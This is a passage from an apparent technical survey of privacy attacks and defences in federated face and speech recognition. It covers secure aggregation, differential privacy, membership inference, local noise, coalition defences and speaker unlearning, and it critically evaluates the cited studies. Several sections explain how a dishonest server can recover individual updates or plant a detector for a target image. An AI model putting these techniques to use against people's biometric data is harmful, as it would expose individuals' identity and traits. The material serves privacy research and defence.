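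| Federated | Server that sees each personalised model | Speaker matching | EER of 5% | Voices, five minutes of the suspect's speech (Nguyen and colleagues) |
| Federated | Server that sees 300 rounds | Record-level membership | 68.7% of members found at 0.1% false positives | Object pictures, ten clients (Zhu and colleagues) |
| Federated | Eavesdropper | Record-level membership | 73.8% accuracy | Location records, 1,750 known members (Lu and colleagues) |
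| Coreset sharing | Eavesdropper | Record-level membership | 55% accuracy | Location records, less accurate model (Lu and colleagues) |
| Split federated learning | Server | Reconstruction | 38.8 dB | Object pictures (*FedPix*) |
| Small encoded pictures | Server with a trained decoder | Reconstruction | 13.8 dB | Clothing pictures (*FedPix*) |
| Face embeddings | Recipient with a copy of the network | Template inversion | 95.1% matched at 0.1% false matches | Faces, ArcFace (Shen and colleagues) |
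| Face vectors with noise | Fellow participant | Reconstruction | 9.9 dB | Faces, ε = 50 (*Adversarial Representation Sharing*) |

Membership attacks with similar reported percentages can provide very different strengths of evidence. If an attack detects 68.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 687. If an attack is right 73.8% of the time, with equal error rates for members and non-members, a positive result multiplies them by only 2.8. Decibel scores for reconstructed faces can't be converted into either figure, because a blurred face may still be recognisable and a sharp one may show the wrong person.

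The attackers also start with different knowledge. The attacker in Nguyen et al. has recordings of a suspect, whereas the eavesdropper in Lu et al. knows the membership of thousands of records. Most rows concern a single scheme, so a low figure could reflect the scheme, the data or a weak attack.

### An experiment that would compare all three

A direct test could use WebFace4M, the face dataset from Öztürk and Marcel's membership study. The experimenters would draw 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members at random and set aside five pictures of each person for the attack, preferably taken on different occasions from the training pictures. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would then correspond to ten non-members, enough for a rough estimate.

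All three schemes would start from the same network, trained on other people in the collection. One hundred simulated organisations would each hold 100 members, so that each could learn to tell people apart:

1. For centralised training, the organisations pool the pictures and continue training the network.
2. For federated learning, they continue training it by federated averaging.
3. For representation sharing, they upload embeddings from the starting network, and the server trains additional layers on them.

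Training would stop when the three systems had the same EER on people outside the experiment. If one scheme could not reach that level, the experimenters would have to stop the other two earlier.

They would then measure what an outsider learns by running the same person-level attack on all three finished systems, using the five new pictures and a threshold set on separate people. Next, they would test the same people for membership using everything the server had received, including the updates from every round or the uploaded embeddings. The increase in members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be the additional leakage from the exchange. In centralised training, the server has the pictures, so it needs no attack.

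The same design would work for voices if each speaker had recordings made on several days and with several microphones. With plain face embeddings, the server would probably find most members, because it only has to compare new pictures with stored vectors. The result for federated updates is harder to predict and would probably depend on how many people's data each organisation held.

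## Protecting updates and trained models

In federated averaging, the server needs only the sum of the clients' updates, but many of the attacks described so far work because it also sees each update separately. Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum without seeing the individual updates. The sum and the finished model can still leak information, and differential privacy is designed to limit that leakage.

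### Masks that cancel in the sum

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for every weight. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at a limit R, as hours do on a clock, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to R − 1 and reveals nothing by itself.

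Suppose R is 100 and clients A, B and C have updates of 12, 30 and 25 for one weight. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 75, and B and C on 20.

| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +40, +75 | 27 |
| B | 30 | −40, +20 | 10 |
| C | 25 | −75, −20 | 30 |

The server adds 27, 10 and 30 and gets 67, which is also the sum of the three updates.

Phones often lose their connection. If C goes offline before sending anything, the server gets 27 + 10 = 37 instead of 42, the sum of A's and B's updates, because their masks with C have not cancelled. Every client therefore gives the others encrypted pieces of its mask secrets in advance, and a large enough group can combine the pieces. The server then recovers the masks 75 and 20, subtracts them from 37, and gets −58, which wraps around to 42.

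This repair can expose C's update if C's message was late rather than lost. The server then holds both the message and C's masks, and can compute 30 + 75 + 20 = 125, or 25 after wrapping, which is C's update. To prevent this, each client adds a second, private mask. The server may ask the other clients for pieces of either a client's pairwise masks or its private mask, and honest clients never supply both.

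The protocol protects against an honest-but-curious server if more than half of the clients must cooperate to recover a secret. The required share rises to two thirds if the server may lie about who dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read the memory of some clients. With about 1,000 clients and a million weights, the protocol increases the data each client transfers by 73%. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies recovering masks as the main obstacle to using such protocols with many more users.

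Clients also need new masks in every round. Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, criticise MicroSecAgg, a protocol that saves traffic by reusing masks. In the example, A's masks add up to 15 after wrapping. If A used 15 again in the next round and sent 33, subtracting its first message from its second would show that its update had risen by 6. Zhang and colleagues propose deriving a new mask each time from a fixed secret and the round number, which keeps most of the traffic savings.

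### Attacks that work on the sum

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, so it prevents attacks that need to examine one. These include linking a personalised model to a speaker, rebuilding a clip from a gradient, the gender attack of Feng and colleagues, and FedMIA, which compares one client's update with everyone else's. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a membership attack on individual clients' models had a precision of 61% to 70% without masks and about 50% with them. However, the attacker in that test used only the masked messages, and a real server also has their sum.

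Hiding individual updates does not stop attacks on the shared model. Suri and colleagues tracked the global model's loss from round to round, and *SLMIA-SR* needed only the finished speaker recogniser. In the attack by Melis and colleagues, the attacker was another client, which never saw individual updates.

Summing participants' updates makes it harder to tell whose data an attack has detected. According to *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), which describes a collaboration between pharmaceutical companies, a participant could learn that some company had used a particular training sample but not which company, provided that every company took part in every round.

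An attacker can exploit changes in which phones take part from round to round. If phones A, B and C train in one round and only A and B in the next, and A's and B's updates have changed little, subtracting the second sum from the first gives roughly C's update. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) presents a way for the server to recover individual updates without a list of participants, by first working out from the sums who took part. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) finds that membership inference is more accurate when the attacker separates only the few features it needs instead of whole updates.

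A server that breaks the protocol can get around the masks. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) exploit the fact that nothing forces the server to send every client the same model. If all clients but one receive a model that produces zero gradients, the sum equals the remaining client's update, however many clients take part.

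### Can a crowd hide one update?

Even with an honest server and a single round, the other clients' updates may be poor cover. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, treat the sum of the other updates, y, as noise that hides the target's update. The server sees x + y and has to decide whether the target sent x or x′. How easily it can do so depends on

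Δ = √[ (x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′) ]

where the matrix Σ records how much y varies in each direction. With one weight, Δ is the difference between the two candidates divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If y follows a normal distribution and Δ is 2, the best test makes both kinds of error 16% of the time.

Every further weight adds a little evidence. For n other clients and a model with d weights, the pair of updates that is easiest to tell apart has

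Δ ≥ 2 √(d/n)

if all updates have the same maximum length. With 210 weights and 59 other clients this is already 3.8, and with a million weights and 399 other clients it is 100, at which errors practically disappear. Adding clients helps only if their number is large compared with the number of weights, and in practice it is usually far smaller.

Ngo and colleagues tested the attack on one-layer networks with 210 weights for census records and 7,850 for handwritten digits, with 60 to 90 clients in the round. On the census records, the false-positive and false-negative rates could both be as low as 0.5%, so a positive result multiplied the odds by about 200. On the digits, both rates could be even lower. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 hardly changed the results.

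Some assumptions in this test strongly favour the server. It knew both candidate updates exactly, and the researchers had searched thousands of simulated updates for the pair that was easiest to distinguish. A real server could seldom know a candidate update exactly, because an update depends on everything the client trained on. The server also estimated Σ from 25,000 simulated updates. For a model with a million weights, it would need more than a million simulated updates, or some simplification. Other assumptions favour the client, notably that the attacker watches only the first round.

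The result therefore shows that secure aggregation alone cannot provide a general privacy guarantee. It does not establish whether a server with five minutes of someone's speech could detect that person in a sum of 400 updates, and the speaker-matching studies described earlier did not test this.

### Differential privacy

A guarantee requires noise that the system controls. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

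Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that the two datasets produce any given output with almost the same probability. δ allows for rare failures and should be tiny.

The definition of "neighbouring" determines who is protected. D and D′ differ by one recording or image at record level, and by everything one person contributed at user level.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be the outputs that make an attacker answer "member". If D includes the target's data and D′ does not, then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the true-positive rate and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false-positive rate, so

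true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

This holds for every attacker, including one with unlimited computing power. The table gives the limit when δ is negligible.

| ε | e^ε | Limit at 1% false positives | Limit at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | None | 30% |

At ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives an upper limit of 2,981% on the true-positive rate, which excludes nothing. Applying the definition to negative answers as well lowers the limit only to 99.97%. Real attacks may perform much worse than this limit, but the protection then comes from the attacker's weakness rather than the guarantee.

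The formula can also be used to infer a lower bound on ε from an attack's success. The attack on the ECAPA-TDNN in *SLMIA-SR* found 33.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be impossible if the model had a user-level ε below about 5.8, the natural logarithm of the ratio of those rates (338). Ngo and colleagues used the same reasoning to audit secure aggregation, and found that even at ε = 7 its δ would have to be above 0.1.

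A record-level guarantee weakens quickly for someone with many recordings. Removing one clip can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing k clips can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε), and δ grows too. With ε = 1 per clip, eight clips bring the total to 8, which reaches the last row of the table. The median phone in Google's wake-phrase training held 175 clips, so even ε = 0.1 per clip would come to 17.5 for its owner. User-level protection avoids this, but only if the system counts users correctly. If it treats each device as a user, someone whose phone and tablet both take part in training gets twice the stated ε.

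To limit one client's influence, the system shortens any update longer than a length C. It then adds random noise in proportion to C. Who adds the noise depends on whom the clients trust. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) distinguishes central differential privacy, in which a trusted server receives the updates and then adds noise, from local differential privacy, in which each client adds noise before sending its update.

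Local noise reduces accuracy more than central noise does. If central noise has standard deviation σ, then 400 clients that each add noise of that size produce total noise with standard deviation 20σ, because the variances add. *Lotto* (2024) describes a compromise that uses secure aggregation. Each client adds an equal share of the noise, here with standard deviation σ/20, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ. A single update would have too little noise to be safe, but the server sees only the sum. If the server controls many of the clients, it can subtract their shares, and the remaining noise may be too weak.

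### Noise in speech-emotion models

Feng, Peri and Narayanan (2022), in *User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition*, added local noise to the updates of the emotion models that an earlier section showed to leak gender. They used the same three speech collections, with two kinds of acoustic input for each. Training lasted 200 rounds, each involving a tenth of the clients. Both columns of the table give the range of balanced accuracy across the six combinations of collection and input when the attacker sees one update per client.

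| ε | Emotion accuracy lost (points) | Gender inferred correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | 78.4–93.2 |
| 50 | Up to 2.2 | 51.7–69.3 |
| 25 | 0.4–3.1 | 50.5–58.6 |
| 10 | 0.8–3.4 | 49.8–52.2 |
| 5 | 3.0–8.8 | 48.9–50.1 |

At ε = 10, the attacker did no better than guessing at the speaker's gender, and the emotion model lost at most 3.4 points. This result depended on the attacker seeing only one update. When several updates from the same client leaked, gender inference improved greatly at ε = 25 and 50. As with noisy class embeddings, averaging the updates cancels much of the noise but preserves the effect of the speaker's gender, which is the same in every update.

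Feng and colleagues also reused a classifier trained on updates without noise, so the attack was not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knows the defence would add the same noise to the shadow updates and train a new classifier, which might recover some of the lost accuracy even from one update.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the name suggests. Feng and colleagues set δ to 0.5, so the bound permits an attacker to find half of all targets without a single false positive. They compute the noise as

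σ = s √(2qT ln(1/δ)) / ε

where q is the share of clients in each round, T is the number of rounds and s is the most that a change in the data can alter the update. Choosing δ = 0.00001 instead would require about four times as much noise. They also calculate s for datasets that differ by one sample, which makes this a record-level guarantee despite the title. By their own formula, covering all of a client's clips would multiply the noise by the number of clips. The emotion model already lost up to nine points at ε = 5, and would probably not survive that.

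Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Effective Speaker Property Privacy Protection in Federated Learning*, disguise the speech before training instead of adding noise to the update. Their method, Pro-Ind, protects one chosen trait:

1. A network trained to recognise the trait, for example gender, turns the client's sentence into a vector c.
2. The client picks a substitute c̃ from the vectors of other recordings, with a probability proportional to e^(−ε·d), where d is the angle between c̃ and c.
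3. A speech synthesiser produces the sentence again with c̃ in place of c, and the client trains on the result.

A smaller ε gives a stronger disguise because the client is less likely to pick the closer substitute. With two possible substitutes at distances of 0.1 and 0.5, the client picks the closer one 88% of the time at ε = 5 but only 60% at ε = 1.

The experiments used CREMA-D, with 30 speakers for the shadow models and the rest as clients. Without protection, attacks on gender, age and race succeeded roughly 83% to 85% of the time, and the emotion model was 66% to 67% accurate. Tan and colleagues compared Pro-Ind with adding noise to the update and with a similar disguise that changes the whole voice. Pro-Ind protected best of the three and reduced accuracy only slightly, but adding noise to the update reduced it sharply at small values of ε. Hiding age or race did not stop the gender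 attack, so a client has to know in advance which trait to protect.

Equal values of ε do not mean equal protection in this comparison. Pro-Ind limits the ratio of two probabilities to e^(ε·d(c, c′)), so its guarantee is weakest for vectors that are far apart, as those of a typical man and a typical woman may be. The proof also omits a normalising constant, and including it can double the exponent. The guarantee covers only one sentence, but a phone that trains on 175 sentences reveals 175 substitutes, which tend to lie near the speaker's own vector.

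### A server that plants a detector

Local noise should also protect against a dishonest server, since the client adds it before the server receives anything. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, calculated how much noise this takes. Their clients convert images into vectors, disturb the vectors and then train on them. The server has the vector T of a target image and plants two layers in the model that compute

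z = max(τ − ‖X − T‖₁, 0)

for each input X, where ‖X − T‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. Only an input closer to T than τ makes z positive, and only then is the gradient of the second layer's bias different from zero. The server reads the answer from that one number.

Suppose T is (3, 1) and τ is 0.5. If the client has the target image, the distance is 0 and the detector responds. If noise turns the client's vector into (3.4, 0.8), the distance is 0.6 and the attack misses the image. Noise can also move a different image's vector close enough to T to cause a false alarm.

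If half the targets are members, no attack on data protected by ε-local differential privacy can be right more often than e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.8% at ε = 6. On two object-image datasets, the planted detector's accuracy came close to 100% as ε approached 6. A related attack on the attention layers of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, came close to 100% at ε = 3, where the models had already lost much of their accuracy. With one noise method on CIFAR-10, the model lost at least 20% of its accuracy when there was enough noise to keep the detector below 80%.

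The experiments did not include faces, and the detector is built to detect one exact image. To find a person, a server could use a face embedding as T and set τ wide enough to cover other photographs of the same face. Face recognition networks place such photographs close together, as the detector would require, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### Clients that defend together

Noise also lowers accuracy for clients with nothing sensitive to hide. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, let some of the clients form a coalition against membership inference. Their method, CoFedMID, has three parts:

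- In each round, every member trains on only some of the classes in its data. Together the members cover all classes, and each member's share shrinks as training goes on.
- Members bring back some of the skipped examples that improve the model most, with a penalty for predicting them too confidently.
- Members add noise to the last layers of their models that cancels when the server averages them.

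For the third part, client k draws a random number δ′ₖ, and the coalition adjusts it:

δₖ = δ′ₖ − (wₖ / ‖w‖²) Σⱼ wⱼ δ′ⱼ

where wₖ is the client's weight in the average. Two clients with weights of 0.5 that draw 0.4 and −0.2 end up with 0.3 and −0.3, so the average is unchanged. This resembles the masks of secure aggregation, but the noise is small and does not hide the update completely. As the paper describes it, a client adds the same number to every affected weight, and a server might be able to estimate that number from their average shift.

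Bai and colleagues tested CoFedMID, a defence used by a coalition of clients, against seven membership inference attacks that follow training over many rounds, including two versions of FedMIA. Ten clients trained on CIFAR-100 images. Without a defence, the attacks had a mean AUC of 0.77 and found about 7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When five clients used CoFedMID, the mean AUC fell to 0.53 and the attacks found 1.7% of members, while the model's accuracy fell from 46% to 43%. When the same five clients used differentially private training instead, the attacks found 5.7% of members and accuracy fell by five points. When all ten clients used a defence, accuracy fell by four points with CoFedMID and by 16 with differentially private training.

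An attack that finds 1.7% of members at that false-positive rate still multiplies the odds that a flagged record belongs to a member by 17, and CoFedMID offers no mathematical guarantee. Bai and colleagues also tested an attacker who identifies the coalition and averages its members' models, which cancels the noise. One version of FedMIA then found 5.4% to 5.5% of members on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.5% for the same attack on undefended clients, although its AUC was lower. They conclude that the defence is robust, but this result suggests it is not robust against an attacker who needs only a few confident identifications.

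The method assumes that all members are honest and that each has data from several classes. For face or speaker recognition, it would therefore suit hospitals or banks that hold data on many people better than phones with one owner.

### Making a speech recogniser forget a speaker

If someone withdraws consent after training, the reliable remedy is to retrain the model without their recordings, which takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning is meant to achieve the same result by adjusting the existing model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* applies it to speakers in a speech recogniser built on HuBERT.

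The researchers fine-tuned the recogniser on 100 speakers from the VCTK collection and then tried to make it forget five of them. They attached a small speaker classifier to the encoder's sixth layer, used it to compute an embedding for each clip, and located the centre c of each cluster of embeddings from the five speakers. Then they trained the encoder further with the loss

L = log(1 + e^((cos(x, c) − m)/τ))

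for each embedding x of a forgotten speaker, where m is a margin (set to 0) and τ controls the steepness. If τ were 0.1, a clip with a cosine of 0.8 to its old centre would have a loss of 8, and one at right angles to it a loss of 0.7. Training therefore disperses each forgotten speaker's cluster. Meanwhile, the recogniser keeps practising transcription on the other 95 speakers.

The relevant comparison is with a model retrained without the five speakers. The membership score in the table is the percentage from a logistic regression used to recognise training speakers from the encoder's outputs for new clips.

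| Model | Word errors, forgotten speakers (%) | Word errors, new speakers (%) | Membership score, forgotten | Membership score, other 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.90 | 7.69 | 60.1 | 70.4 |
| Retrained without the five | 11.05 | 7.06 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| After unlearning | 9.55 | 7.30 | 52.6 | 74.8 |

For the forgotten speakers, the membership score fell to almost exactly the retrained model's score. Two older methods also lowered it to 53.4 or less while transcribing the forgotten speakers well, but both transcribed them better than the original model did, which is unexpected for a model meant to have forgotten them.

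These tests show that the information is hidden from a linear classifier, but not that it has been removed. In the face experiments, a neural network could still predict gender from embeddings after linear classifiers had failed, and the same could happen here. The word error rates also suggest that the forgotten speakers retain some influence on the model. Unlearning moved the error rate for these speakers only 30% of the way from the original model's rate to the retrained model's, although that figure is uncertain because there were only five speakers.

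The membership test is also unreliable in the encoder's early layers, where it scored above 80% on the five speakers even for the retrained model. That model had not been trained on their speech, so the test was detecting something other than membership there. The sixth layer gives better evidence, since the test scored 75% for the original model and 52% for the retrained one. After unlearning, the score was close to the retrained model's.

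Unlearning also made the other 95 speakers easier to detect, with a score of 74.8 compared with 69.8 after retraining. Anyone who kept a copy of the original model could compare it with the unlearned one to find the voices whose embeddings had changed most. A stronger test would train new neural attackers on many models with and without a given speaker. It could also check whether the unlearned model relearns the speaker from a few clips faster than the retrained model does.

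### Which protection addresses which attack

The last four rows of the table cover protections from earlier sections.

| Protection | Observer | Goal it addresses | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Honest-but-curious server | Identity, trait or reconstruction from one client's update | The sum, the finished model, and updates if the server cheats |
| User-level noise on the sum | Fellow clients and holders of the finished model; also the server if clients add the noise under secure aggregation | Person-level membership | Much more as ε grows |
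| Local noise on data or updates | Server, even a dishonest one | Any inference from one client's update | Little at small ε, but accuracy suffers |
| Pro-Ind | Server | One chosen trait | Other traits, and the chosen one over many sentences |
| CoFedMID | Server and fellow clients | Record-level membership | Some members, especially if the attacker knows the coalition |
| Speaker unlearning | Holder of the current model | Membership of a speaker who withdraws | Older copies, and possibly traces that a linear test misses |
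| Identity projection | Recipient of general-purpose embeddings | Identity | Whatever nonlinear attackers can recover |
| TEMPER | Recipient of face embeddings | Gender or ethnicity | Identity, which the embedding has to keep |
| FedHide | Server and fellow clients | Identity from a class embedding | Similarity to neighbours, and more over many rounds |
| Training on more accents first | Server | Accent | Accents not covered, and perhaps covered ones if the attacker rebuilds the shadow models |
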